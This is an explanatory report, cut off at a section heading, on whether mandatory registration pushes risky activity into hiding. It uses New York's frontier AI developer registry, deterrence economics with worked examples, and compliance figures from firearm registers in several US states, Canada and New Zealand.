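# Does Mandatory Registration Drive Risky Technology Development Out of Sight?

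## What registration is and how people respond to it

Registration is a legal duty to tell an authority who you are and what you hold or do. It does not require the authority's approval. Governments keep registers of cars, companies, land, medical devices and, in many countries, firearms. An old objection to registering dangerous things is that people who don't want officials watching them will stay off the register or take their business abroad, leaving a list of the people the authority was least worried about.

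The objection now applies to artificial intelligence. On November 10, 2026, New York opened a portal where the largest AI developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). An office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened the registration, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law requiring it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says California and Illinois have passed related laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

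These laws concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, whether or not a company has released them. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters, whereas older systems did a single job. Legislators commonly identify frontier models by their training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model using huge quantities of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

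The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform that many. Developers must register only if they exceed this threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

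### Four kinds of rule

Driving offers an everyday example of each. A car's owner registers it by giving the motor vehicle agency her name, her address and the car's identification number, which the agency records. To drive the car, she needs a licence. Licensing is a legal duty to get approval before acting, and the authority can refuse that approval or withdraw it later. If she hits another car, the law in many places requires her to report the collision, which is after-the-fact notification. Racing on a public street is banned, so she cannot get permission to do it.

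*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, describes a licence as permission for something the law otherwise prohibits and registration as closer to ticking a box, but warns that regulators often mix the two up. For instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits and deciding to approve it, so the scheme is effectively licensing. Registration can also be one of several duties. Every medical device manufacturer has to register and list its devices before selling them, and some higher-risk devices also need approval. All manufacturers then have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

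Registration differs from licensing even when the penalty for not registering is heavy. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who agree to act for a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days, but the department does not choose who may be an agent. Wilful failure to register can bring up to five years in prison.

New York's AI rule is a form of registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the Act that creates the register, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That ban resembles a licensing rule, but the section contains no step at which an official approves or rejects the developer. The statement covers the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and a firm that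 doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. A separate part of the Act adds after-the-fact notification, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident.

### Why governments keep registers

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) treats registration as a condition of taking part legally in a jurisdiction, which means that a government agency has to know the person, firm, property or product exists. She calls the result legibility, a term she takes from James Scott's work on how modern states came to know their populations. An activity is legible when an official can learn from records alone who does it, where, and on what scale.

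States first registered land and people to collect tax. Villagers knew who farmed which strip of land, often under overlapping rights, but a tax collector from the capital did not. Officials solved this with maps that tied each plot to a person who owed tax on it, which required people to have fixed names. In Hadfield's account, the Qin dynasty in China began imposing legal surnames in the fourth century B.C.E., and colonial powers much later did the same to people they administered.

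Many later registers also served the people on them. A landowner with a recorded title can borrow against the land. A company's filing gives anyone who wants to sue it an address for delivering the papers, and courts would work badly without such addresses. Medieval guilds kept lists of who could practise a trade, which protected members from competition and gave rulers something to tax. The registers of lawyers and doctors became part of a licensing system. Only people on the list may practise, so the state can punish misconduct by striking off a name.

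A registrant may have more to fear than filling in the form, because officials who drew up a list for information can later use it to decide whom to tax, restrict or shut down.

Registration also has a more mundane benefit for regulators. Guha and colleagues point out that if two hospitals report accidents with what may be the same product, a register supplies the names and identities needed to establish whether it is. They are less enthusiastic about registers that stand alone. They think the benefit is clearest when officials have a decision to make with the information, since the system costs money to run and someone has to check that the filings are true.

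### Five responses to a duty to register

The obvious response is to register, and some registrants also behave differently afterwards. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once registration requirements came in. But registrants may disclose very little. Almost 55% of the US clinical trials in one sample they cite were breaking federal reporting rules. A delay could cost thousands of dollars a day, but officials had shied away from punishing anyone.

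A person can instead give up the activity because of the rule (exit), break the rule by continuing in the same jurisdiction without registering (concealment), or move the activity to another jurisdiction (relocation). Relocation does not always exempt a firm from the rule. New York's law covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a developer that moved its offices to New Jersey but kept serving New Yorkers would still have to file.

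The remaining response is to change the activity so that it falls outside the definition. Most registration duties have a threshold, a size or property above which the duty applies, so people know exactly how much they would have to change. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, the chip designer Nvidia produced slower ones that fell under the limit. A register with a threshold can be avoided in the same way. Guha and colleagues suggest that AI developers could do something similar if registration depended on test scores, by modifying a model so that it fails the test but keeps its abilities.

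Displacement is activity that continues after a rule takes effect, but in a place, in a form, or among people that the rule does not reach. Concealment and relocation count as displacement, while registering and exit do not. Redesign has to be judged case by case. For example, the rule has worked if a redesigned chip is slower and cannot do the task that raised concern, but it is displacement if the chip falls under the limit on paper and still does the task.

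If a registered dealer closes and his customers go to an unregistered one, the dealer has exited, but the trade has moved to someone the rule does not reach. It therefore helps to distinguish claims about the displacement of particular people from claims about the displacement of the activity as a whole.

People mostly choose whichever of the five responses would burden them least, so the same registration form can produce near-universal compliance in one field and very little in another.

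### Counting what nobody reports

To know whether a register has driven an activity out of sight, one would want to know the hidden share, the fraction of the regulated activity that the authority does not know about. Nobody can count this share directly, because a case that officials can count is no longer hidden, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

One way to estimate the number of hidden cases is to estimate the total from other sources, such as a survey or manufacturers' sales, and subtract the registered cases. But a small error in the total can cause a large error in the difference. If the register has 900 names and the best estimate of the total is 1,000, give or take ten percent, the number of hidden cases could be anything from zero to 200. Surveys also have the weakness of asking people to admit to an offence.

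Researchers can also compare recorded activity before and after a rule takes effect, preferably with a similar place that did not adopt the rule as a comparison, since prices and other laws change too. Or they can look for indirect evidence of the activity, such as the raw materials and electricity it uses, accidents, and police seizures.

Some technologies leave clearer traces than others. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) ranks three kinds of programme by how easily an outsider could detect them. Nuclear weapons need large plants and special materials, which monitors can look for with satellites, seismic instruments and air sampling, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the inspectors for a time. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as a suspicious order to a DNA synthesis company or a vaccination campaign with no obvious reason. For AI, he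 finds nothing to detect. For example, he says that training a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on rented computers looks like weather forecasting from outside.

That example is small, though. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model of that size would have to train on roughly 240 trillion tokens to cross New York's threshold, so the difficulty of spotting it is only weak evidence that a developer could hide a much larger training run.

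A register alone is little evidence of what happened to the businesses missing from it. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 fireworks workshops of equal size, all listed in a trade directory. The government introduces registration, the directory closes, and a year later the register has 700 names. A minister announces that 300 dangerous workshops have shut. A critic replies that they have moved into garages. The figure of 700 is consistent with both claims, and also with the 300 having moved across the border and shipping their fireworks back.

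If the 300 workshops shut down, they have exited and the hidden share is zero. If they all carry on unregistered, the share is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent. If they move abroad, the hidden share is zero within the country, but the authority can't see 30 percent of the workshops that supply the country's customers. The hidden share therefore depends partly on whether the total counts workshops in the country or workshops that supply its customers.

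Sales of black powder would help show what happened to the missing workshops. If sales hold steady, those workshops are probably still operating, unless the other 700 have grown. If sales fall by 30 percent, the missing workshops have closed or left the country. Import figures will not show which, because customers of a closed workshop may buy from existing foreign makers. To tell whether the workshops closed or moved, someone has to look for the old owners across the border.

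A rule drives an activity out of sight only if people could see the activity earlier, through trade directories, advertisements, publications or company announcements, and it has since become harder to see. Before a register exists, an authority may know almost nothing about an activity, and a person who ignores the new duty to register is no more hidden than before. A researcher who counts only the people who failed to register has measured non-compliance, which can be high even when nothing has gone into hiding.

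### The dispute

One side holds that, in Hadfield's words, "you can't regulate what you can't see". She would therefore start with a registry of frontier models before anyone writes safety standards for them. She argues that private companies hold most of the knowledge about what these models can do, and that governments largely know what the companies have chosen to disclose. Her remark that the United States has no AI-specific registration regime is out of date now that New York has its law, but a list of names and owners does little to give governments the knowledge she says they lack.

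The other side holds that compulsion makes people hide or leave. Koonin focuses on leaving. He argues that banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI lab has no such ties and "could relocate, distribute, or open-source" if it found supervision intolerable. He names no lab that has done so. He is also describing continuous supervision, modeled on bank examination, which requires far more of a firm than submitting a form with its address. He still sees real merit in that model, and would require labs operating in the United States to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents that a government body could read. But he denies that any of this restrains developers in other countries.

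Guha and colleagues worry that a burdensome register could slow the work of academic researchers and open-source developers, or lead some of them to stop. Much of what outsiders understand about large models comes from these groups, so officials would then know less, even though nobody would be hiding anything.

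## When registering pays more than hiding

Koonin warns that heavily supervised AI labs would leave, and Guha and colleagues fear that some academics would stop. Whether either happens depends on how the burden of obeying a rule compares with the burden of avoiding it. Economists have a standard method for making such comparisons, which they first developed to study crime.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to get more from it than from spending his time and money in some other way. Offenders, in this view, have the same motives as everyone else and differ in their costs and benefits. If an offence brings a person an income of Y, and a court convicts him with probability p and imposes a punishment worth f, his expected utility is

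pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. If every dollar is worth the same to him, he is risk-neutral, and he only has to subtract the expected penalty, p times f, from his income. A 1 percent chance of a $25,000 fine then weighs as much with him as a certain bill for $250.

### A price for each response

Failing to register is an offence, so its expected penalty works in the same way. But a person facing a new register has other options besides obeying and hiding, and each has its own cost:

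- Registering costs r, which includes fees, delay, and whatever the person fears officials will later do with the information. It also brings a benefit, b, such as legal protection or access to customers who buy only from registered firms.
- Hiding costs h, in lost sales and the trouble of keeping a secret, plus pF, the chance of detection times the penalty F.
- Relocation costs m.
- Exit costs v, the value of the activity to the person, less anything he can recover by selling his equipment.

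The person picks the smallest of r − b, h + pF, m and v. Redesigning a product to fall below a threshold would add a fifth cost. Registering beats hiding when the chance of detection, p, is greater than the break-even value, (r − b − h)/F.

Suppose a hobbyist keeps a high-powered laser in his garage, and his government introduces a register for such lasers with a $50 fee. He values the laser at $4,000 and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a later government will use the register to confiscate it, so he counts $1,000 as a feared loss. Adding the fee makes r $1,050. He gains nothing from registering, and secrecy costs him nothing because the laser never leaves the garage, so b and h are both zero. The penalty for not registering is $25,000, and he puts the chance of detection at 1 percent.

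Hiding therefore costs him $250, and registering costs $1,050. Exit would cost $4,000 and moving abroad more, so he hides. He would register only if the chance of detection rose above 4.2 percent.

The government could also leave detection at 1 percent and raise the fine above $105,000. Or it could lower r. If a law forbade officials to use the register for confiscation, and the hobbyist trusted it, r would fall to the $50 fee, and a 0.2 percent chance of detection would be enough to make him register. Passing such a law would be far cheaper than hiring inspectors, but the hobbyist knows that a later legislature could repeal it.

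### Bigger fines or more inspections

In the arithmetic above, a fourfold increase in the fine has the same effect as a fourfold increase in detection. Becker saw that governments would be tempted to raise the fine, because police and judges cost money, while a fine only transfers it from one person to another. If offenders cared only about the product of p and f, a society would do best to make p almost zero and f enormous.

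He did not think offenders behaved like that. The crime data he cited suggested that they responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his framework means that they like risk. Later work supports this pattern. *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review by Tyler (2024), names perceived certainty of punishment as the most important influence on what people do, and *Deterrence*, a chapter in a series on criminal justice reform, reports far more empirical support for certainty than for severity. A $105,000 fine therefore probably deters less than the arithmetic implies. It may also exceed what the hobbyist owns, in which case raising it further adds nothing. Inspections have the further advantage that an inspector can register the owners he finds, while owners whom a large fine fails to frighten stay unknown.

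People decide whether to register based on what they believe p to be. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* (2018) starts from the criminological finding that people's perceived risk of being caught often differs substantially from the true risk. A hobbyist who wrongly believes that inspectors find one hidden laser in twenty will register, and an authority with few inspectors may prefer not to correct him.

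### Firms that need customers

Now suppose a company makes the same lasers and sells them to hospitals that buy only from registered suppliers. Registration costs it $200,000 in staff time and delay, but the hospital contracts bring in $2 million of profit. Its r − b is minus $1.8 million, so it registers even if it is certain that nobody will ever inspect it. If the contracts were worth only $150,000, registering would cost a net $50,000, and with a $1 million penalty and no costs of secrecy the company would hide unless the chance of detection exceeded 5 percent. (One could instead treat the lost contracts as a cost of hiding. The answer is the same so long as nobody counts them twice.)

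As under New York's law, the company gains nothing by moving away if foreign suppliers have to register too. But if the hospitals will buy from any foreign factory, registered or not, their contracts give the company no reason to stay.

The penalty for being caught can also include damage to a company's reputation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the inequality to companies that handle personal data under Indian law. A company complies when the yearly cost of compliance is less than the chance of a detected breach times the sum of the fine and the reputational damage. If compliance costs 100 million rupees, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational damage is 1 billion, complying is cheaper once the chance of a detected breach exceeds about 2.9 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the fine, which the authority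 might never impose in full.

A field experiment in Malawi comes closer to showing the effects of r and b. In *How should the government bring small firms into the formal system?*, Campos, Goldstein and McKenzie studied more than 3,000 small businesses that had not registered. Registering a business name cost only a few dollars, but an owner in the capital had to make two return trips to another city, at about $32 in bus fares. Officials hardly enforced the requirement. The researchers offered to handle the process for some firms at no charge, and about 75 percent of those firms registered. They offered another group help with both business and tax registration, but only about 4 percent registered for tax, which would have committed a typical firm to roughly $18 a month in tax and a monthly trip to the tax office.

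With p close to zero, most owners still signed up once r was close to zero and registering carried no further duties. It probably helped that the business registry and the tax authority did not share information about firms, although the experiment did not test that separately. The certificate alone brought firms no measurable benefit, but profits rose by 15 percent at firms that also attended an information session with a bank, where they could open a business account. These were market traders and small shops, and nobody wanted to ban what they did, so the experiment shows how people respond to fees and taxes but is little evidence of how an owner who fears confiscation would respond.

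### Hidden share and total risk

Even if some people hide, the rule does not necessarily make anyone less safe. In another invented case, 100 projects each carry a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, so the expected number of accidents is 1.0. The government introduces registration. Projects that register receive inspections and safety advice, and their risk falls to 0.6 percent, while projects that hide stop consulting outside experts, and their risk rises to 2 percent.

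If 10 projects hide, the 90 registered ones contribute 0.54 expected accidents and the hidden ones 0.20. The total is 0.74, so the rule has driven a tenth of the projects out of sight and still cut expected accidents by about a quarter. With 20 in hiding the total is 0.88. Accidents return to their old level when the hidden share reaches

(1 − 0.6)/(2 − 0.6), or about 29 percent.

The break-even share is the amount by which registration lowers a project's risk, divided by the difference in risk between a hidden project and a registered one. It changes a lot under different assumptions about the two risks.

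| Yearly risk if registered | Yearly risk if hidden | Hidden share above which accidents rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.9% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.6% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 67% |

A register that collects only names and addresses probably does little for safety, so it belongs nearer the second row than the first, and a fairly small amount of hiding could cancel its benefit. It is also the least burdensome kind to join. Adding inspections and safety conditions makes each registration more useful to the public, but it also raises r, which tends to make more people hide.

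If 20 projects close, 10 hide and 70 register, expected accidents fall further, to 0.62, although society also loses whatever the 20 were producing. Pollution rules involve the same tension. Baksi and Bose (2016), in *Informal sector, regulatory compliance, and leakage*, model regulated firms that can buy their dirtiest components from unregulated workshops. In their model, stricter rules can raise or lower total pollution, depending on whether the shift towards dirtier producers outweighs the effect of the rules on the scale of production.

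### Does hiding make people more dangerous?

The example assumed that a project's risk doubles when it hides. Driving offers some evidence on whether that is reasonable, though it concerns licensing rather than registration, and many unlicensed drivers could not get a licence. For years most American states refused licences to migrants without legal status, many of whom drove anyway. Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula (2023), in *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?*, compared four states that began granting them licences with two that did not, using records of fatal crashes from 1990 to 2019. In the four states that granted licences, the share of these crashes in which a driver fled fell by 20 to more than 50 percent, depending on the estimation method.

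The likely reason is that an unlicensed driver who stays at the scene risks a conviction and perhaps deportation, and so has a motive to flee. But the number of deaths per head did not change significantly, so the study provides no evidence that fleeing had caused many deaths. It also compared six states, which leaves room for other explanations. Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence (2017), in *Providing driver’s licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety*, found a similar pattern after California issued more than 600,000 such licences in a single year. Hit-and-runs fell while the number of accidents stayed about the same.

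Hiding can also make people more careful. Brar (2012), in *Estimation of Fatal Crash Rates for Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers in California*, cites several studies in which drivers with suspended licences kept driving, but drove less and more cautiously so that the police wouldn't stop them. A hidden laboratory might likewise keep its experiments small to avoid attention. Hidden projects could then be safer than they were before the rule, and more hiding wouldn't lead to more accidents.

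### When the riskiest hide

So far we have assumed that all 100 projects started out equally dangerous. In practice, a careless operator has more to fear from registering than a careful one, because an inspector may shut him down. His r is therefore higher, and he is more likely to hide unless something offsets it.

Suppose the average risk is still 1 percent but is spread unevenly. Ten reckless projects carry a risk of 5.5 percent each and 90 careful ones 0.5 percent each, which again makes 1.0 expected accident a year. As before, registration cuts a project's risk by 40 percent and hiding doubles it. If the 10 reckless projects hide and the careful ones register, the reckless projects contribute 1.10 expected accidents and the careful ones 0.27, for a total of 1.37. The rule therefore backfires when only 10 percent of projects hide, whereas in the earlier example it took 29 percent.

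Most of the apparent improvement in the official statistics would come from the reckless projects dropping out of the figures. The registered projects now have an accident rate of 0.3 percent, and an official who compared this with the old average of 1 percent would credit the rule with a 70 percent improvement.

But selection alone does not produce this reversal. If the same 10 projects, the ones the rule most needed to reach, hid but their risk stayed at 5.5 percent, the total would be 0.82, still lower than with no register. Accidents rise in this example only if hiding makes the reckless projects at least about a third more dangerous.

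Unlicensed drivers seem to be more dangerous than licensed ones. Brar examined two-vehicle fatal crashes in California from 1987 to 2009 and divided each group's share of the at-fault drivers by its share of the innocent drivers, who serve as a rough sample of who was on the road. The ratio was 0.86 for drivers with valid licences and 2.34 for unlicensed drivers, which makes the unlicensed about 2.7 times as likely to cause a fatal crash for the amount they drove. They are also a sizeable group. Together with suspended drivers, they make up 15 percent of drivers in Washington State's fatal crashes, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Unlicensed Drivers on Washington Roads, 2020-2024* (2026).

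It is hard to tell whether unlicensed drivers are more dangerous because reckless people avoid licences or because they miss the training and testing. In 1994 California began to refuse licences to people who could not prove legal residence, which probably added many people to the unlicensed group for reasons unrelated to their driving. If most of the others were unlicensed because they were reckless, the newcomers should have lowered the group's crash rate, but Brar found no systematic change. This is only weak evidence that avoidance by reckless drivers isn't the whole explanation, because nobody knows how many newcomers there were.

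A reckless operator may also be easier to find, because accidents attract investigators and neighbours complain about smoke. If p rises with the project's danger, the higher expected penalty partly offsets the higher r. The worst case for a register is a dangerous operator whose work attracts little attention.

### A discount for coming forward

Governments can also reduce the penalty for people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence. The authority should charge people who report themselves the expected penalty, pF, where p is the probability of being caught, and keep the full penalty, F, for those it catches.

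Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 factories. Each year it inspects 100 of them at random, at a total cost of $200,000, and fines a factory $50,000 if it has spilled chemicals. A factory that spills therefore pays $5,000 in fines on average. Preventing a spill would cost 300 of the factories more than that, so they spill.

The authority now offers to settle for $5,000 with any factory that reports its own spill, and still inspects a tenth of the rest. (A slightly lower settlement would make reporting cheaper, on average, than staying quiet.) The 300 factories report. The other factories have no new reason to spill, because the expected fine is still $5,000. With only 700 factories left to inspect, the authority makes 70 visits and spends $140,000, which saves it $60,000. Deterrence and revenue from fines stay the same. Factories that dislike risk also gain, because they exchange a small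 chance of a large fine for the certainty of a smaller one.

The discount has to be 90 percent of the fine when the chance of detection is 10 percent, and 99 percent when the chance is 1 percent. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to persuade anyone. They also pointed out that some violators underestimate the risk of detection or do not know they have broken a rule.

The result depends on several assumptions. The authority must keep inspecting those who report nothing, or the threat behind the offer disappears. Handling a report must be cheap. In the factory example, the saving disappears if processing each report and payment costs more than about $222. Inspections must also target one factory at a time. Police at a roadside watch every car that passes, so a driver who confesses to speeding saves them almost nothing. And if violations vary in seriousness, a serious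 offender could confess to a minor violation, so in the fuller model only those who admit to the worst harm escape inspection altogether.

In the simple version, everyone also has the same chance of being caught. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, dropped that assumption and found that the best scheme persuades only violators with a high enough risk of being caught to report, while those who are hardest to detect stay quiet. Partial reporting still helps because people who report stop spending money on concealment. Innes (2001) analysed that gain separately in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*.

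Unlike a factory that reports a past spill and pays once, a person who registers late has told officials where to find him from then on. If the government let the hobbyist register his laser late for a $250 penalty, the offer would match his expected penalty, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend. He would still turn it down, because accepting would cost him the $250 plus the $1,050 he was avoiding. Even with a complete amnesty, registering would cost him $1,050, compared with an expected penalty of $250 if he stayed unregistered.

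## Staying unregistered: firearm owners

American gun owners have faced a real version of the laser hobbyist's choice. Several states have banned the sale of semi-automatic rifles such as the AR-15 but let people keep the ones they already owned if they registered them. (A semi-automatic gun reloads itself and fires one shot for each pull of the trigger.) The legal term for these guns, "assault weapons," is contested, and each state defines it differently, usually by listing models and features such as a folding stock or a pistol grip.

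### Registers that came with bans

New York and Connecticut passed laws requiring owners to register certain firearms in 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. New York gave owners until April 2014 to register. The Trace, a news site that covers guns, reported in 2015 that 23,847 people there had registered 44,485 weapons. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, estimated that as many as a million New Yorkers owned weapons the law covered.

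In Connecticut, owners registered about 50,000 guns. A Hartford newspaper columnist, citing industry analysts, wrote that perhaps 350,000 more had gone unregistered, which would mean that owners had registered one gun in eight. Earlier registration laws also had low compliance at first. In California, owners had registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 guns after a year of registration in 1990, according to The Trace. *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?* (Balakrishna and Wilbur, 2021) cites a press report that New Jersey owners had registered or handed in only 2,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 300,000 weapons a year after unregistered possession became a felony. Balakrishna and Wilbur caution that these cases lack complete measurements and have no comparison group.

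Illinois, the most recent case, banned sales of assault-style weapons in January 2023 and gave existing owners until January 1, 2024 to register theirs. Just over 29,000 people had registered nearly 69,000 weapons by the end of 2023, according to NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered*.

### How many owners were there?

All these compliance rates depend on a guess at the total, and in New York it is unclear whether that total counts owners or weapons. The Trace gives the industry figure as a million owners, while Balakrishna and Wilbur cite a press report of a million weapons. The compliance rate is 2.4 percent if the million are owners and 4.4 percent if they are weapons.

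Illinois offers a better test, because everyone who legally owns a gun there needs a Firearm Owner's Identification card. The state police counted 2,415,481 cardholders, according to West Kentucky Star's *Less than 1% of Illinois gun owners have registered*. The 29,000 registrants were about 1.2 percent of cardholders, a figure newspapers repeated widely. But most cardholders probably own no weapon that the ban covers, so they had nothing to register.

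WBEZ, a Chicago public radio station, compared the registrations with a 2022 national poll by the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 20 percent of gun owners said they had an AR-15. WBEZ also reported that gun advocates and experts guessed much lower, putting the number of Illinois cardholders with banned guns in the tens of thousands.

| Assumed number of owners with a covered weapon | Basis | Share registered by the deadline |
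|---|---|---|
| 2,415,481 | Every cardholder | 1.2% |
| 483,000 | A fifth of cardholders, as in the national poll | 6% |
| 90,000 | The upper end of "tens of thousands" | 32% |

The poll figure of a fifth could be too low, because the ban covers many guns besides the AR-15, or too high, because some cardholders own no gun and about 30 percent of cardholders live in Cook County, which had already banned many of the same weapons. The guess of tens of thousands looks too low, since a single dealer, Roger Krahl, told a reporter that he had sold tens of thousands of AR-style guns in the years before the ban. Krahl also said he would be amazed if Illinois had fewer than 10 million covered weapons. If it had 10 million, 0.7 percent of them would be registered.

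The people who supply these totals often have a stake in them. American courts give more protection to weapons in common use, so the gun industry has a legal reason to give high estimates. A high total also makes the register look like a failure. Even so, the Illinois total would have to be implausibly small for the numbers to show majority compliance.

### Why owners stayed off the list

Gun owners have more to fear from registering under a ban, because they are telling the government that they own a gun it has just barred others from buying. Adam Winkler, a law professor who studies gun policy, told WBEZ that such registration was "like asking people to register if they smoke pot".

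Owners also had little reason to expect to be caught. More than 80 Illinois county sheriffs announced that they would not enforce the law. In White County, whose sheriff was among them, 23 of more than 4,300 cardholders registered. The Cook County sheriff supported the law, but his office said it could find an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime, and that warrants for this were very hard to get. A first offence is a misdemeanour. For any owner who seriously feared the list, the chance of detection was surely below the break-even level.

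Connecticut made failure to register a felony but did not look for offenders. Connecticut Public's *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It* reports that Mike Lawlor, the governor's criminal justice official, told reporters the state knew no more about unregistered guns than about illegal drugs. He said the aim was to have fewer of these weapons in circulation, and that the ban on sales would achieve that over time without a complete register.

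Joel Cramer, a Connecticut gun dealer, thought the law pointless but registered anyway, because he wanted to keep shooting and didn't want to risk losing the right to own guns. He said that if he left his rifle unregistered, he could not take it out of the house and would have "a $600 toy sitting in the closet doing nothing". The laser hobbyist lost nothing through secrecy, but a sport shooter would lose most of the pleasure of owning the gun, while someone who keeps a rifle for emergencies would lose very little.

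Some owners were waiting for the courts. Owners can register late, though perhaps at some legal risk, but they cannot take back their information once they register. The wait in Illinois has been long. A federal trial judge struck down much of the Act, but an appeals court upheld the ban in July 2026 (Miller, *Appeals court upholds Illinois assault weapons ban*, 2026). Days earlier, the Supreme Court had agreed to take up the issue in a case involving Cook County, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Federal appeals court upholds Illinois assault weapons ban* (2026).

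Other owners may not have known what to do. The Illinois police opened the registration website only in October 2023 and adopted the final rules two weeks after the deadline. One dealer said some customers didn't realise the law covered their shotguns and pistols.

Most of these owners were no more hidden than before, since the states had no earlier list of assault weapons. But there was some displacement. The head of the Illinois State Rifle Association told WBEZ that many people were moving their guns out of state. Robert Bevis, a Naperville dealer, offered customers a bolt that turns an AR-style rifle into a gun they must reload by hand for each shot. That made the rifle legal without registration, and the owner could put the old part back if the courts overturned the ban.

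### Registers of ordinary guns

Canada tried to register ordinary hunting rifles and shotguns, which it had no plan to ban. A 1995 law required owners to get a licence and then register each gun by 2003. The government told Parliament the net cost would be about C$2 million, since fees would cover nearly everything. By March 2005, the net cost of the whole firearms program, including licensing, had reached just under C$1 billion, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *New management has fixed some inherited problems but serious issues remain* (2006).

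Compliance seems to have been far higher than in the American states. The register eventually held about seven million guns, and a government survey had put the national total at just under eight million. Critics thought this estimate was much too low because the survey relied on owners to admit they had guns. If the true total was 12 million, compliance was under 60 percent, which would still be many times the rate in New York.

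The register's achievements were harder to show. The Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, told a parliamentary committee that the firearms centre's performance report dealt mainly with registration activity and had very little information on outcomes, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca. Parliament abolished the requirement to register ordinary long guns in April 2012. The law, *Bill C-19*, also provided for the destruction of the existing records, according to its official summary.

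Owners of AR-15s, however, still had to register them after 2012 because the gun was a restricted weapon in Canada. When the government banned it in 2020, officials already had their names. A gun owner therefore has reason to fear that a register will eventually help with confiscation, although a later Canadian legislature destroyed the list for ordinary rifles.

New Zealand opened its firearms register in June 2023, in response to the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Gun owners already needed a licence, so the authority knew who they were but not which guns they had. The Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026) reports that 153,311 of 218,271 licence holders, or 70 percent, had registered by August 31, 2026, listing 715,982 firearms. The share was 36 percent in May 2025, based on the count in Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*,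 and passed 50 percent that November.

The remaining 30 percent may still be within the law, because the final deadline is August 31, 2028. Until then, a licence holder must register within 30 days of events such as buying a gun, applying for a new licence or facing enforcement action. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), officials spread registration out this way so that staff could cope. The events also give owners a reason to comply, since anyone who shoots regularly will eventually need a new gun or licence. A minister proposed delaying a further trigger, the purchase of ammunition, to allow time for trust in the register to grow. The ministry advised against the delay, and by November 2025 the Firearms Safety Authority (2025) was listing ammunition purchases among the triggers.

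The triggers don't explain every registration, since about a third of the people on the register in November 2025 had joined before any trigger required them to. Ordinary rifles and shotguns made up around 90 percent of the registered items, and their owners had less reason than an AR-15 owner in Illinois to see registration as a step towards confiscation.

After the deadline, the authority will also be able to use New Zealand's licence list to identify every licence holder who has registered nothing. It can't tell as easily whether someone who registered three guns owns five. New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reported 138,115 registered licence holders and 683,435 firearms in June 2026, or about five guns each. By the end of August, the register had gained some 15,200 people but only 32,500 guns, or about two per new registrant.

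Perhaps the later registrants are occasional shooters who own fewer guns, or some of them are leaving guns off the list. (The two counts may also differ slightly in what they include.) The difference affects the expected size of the register. The police projected 1.1 million guns by mid-2028, but if the remaining 65,000 licence holders register two guns each, the total will be only about 850,000, and that shortfall would not prove that anyone was hiding guns.

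The register remains politically contested. It costs an estimated NZ$8.5 million a year to run, according to the NZ Herald. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for firearms law, campaigned on abolishing it. She cites six breaches of gun owners' data since 2019 in *ACT invokes agree to disagree on firearms registry review*, a statement by her party, ACT New Zealand. Burglars could use a leaked register to find houses with guns, so even owners who trust the government have reason to fear registering.

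On September 23, 2026, a new Arms Act took effect and moved the regulator out of the police. McKee argued that people are more likely to comply and report problems when they trust the regulator (New Zealand Government, *New firearms system takes effect*, 2026). That is plausible, but the climb to 70 percent happened while the police still ran the register.

### Rules at the point of sale

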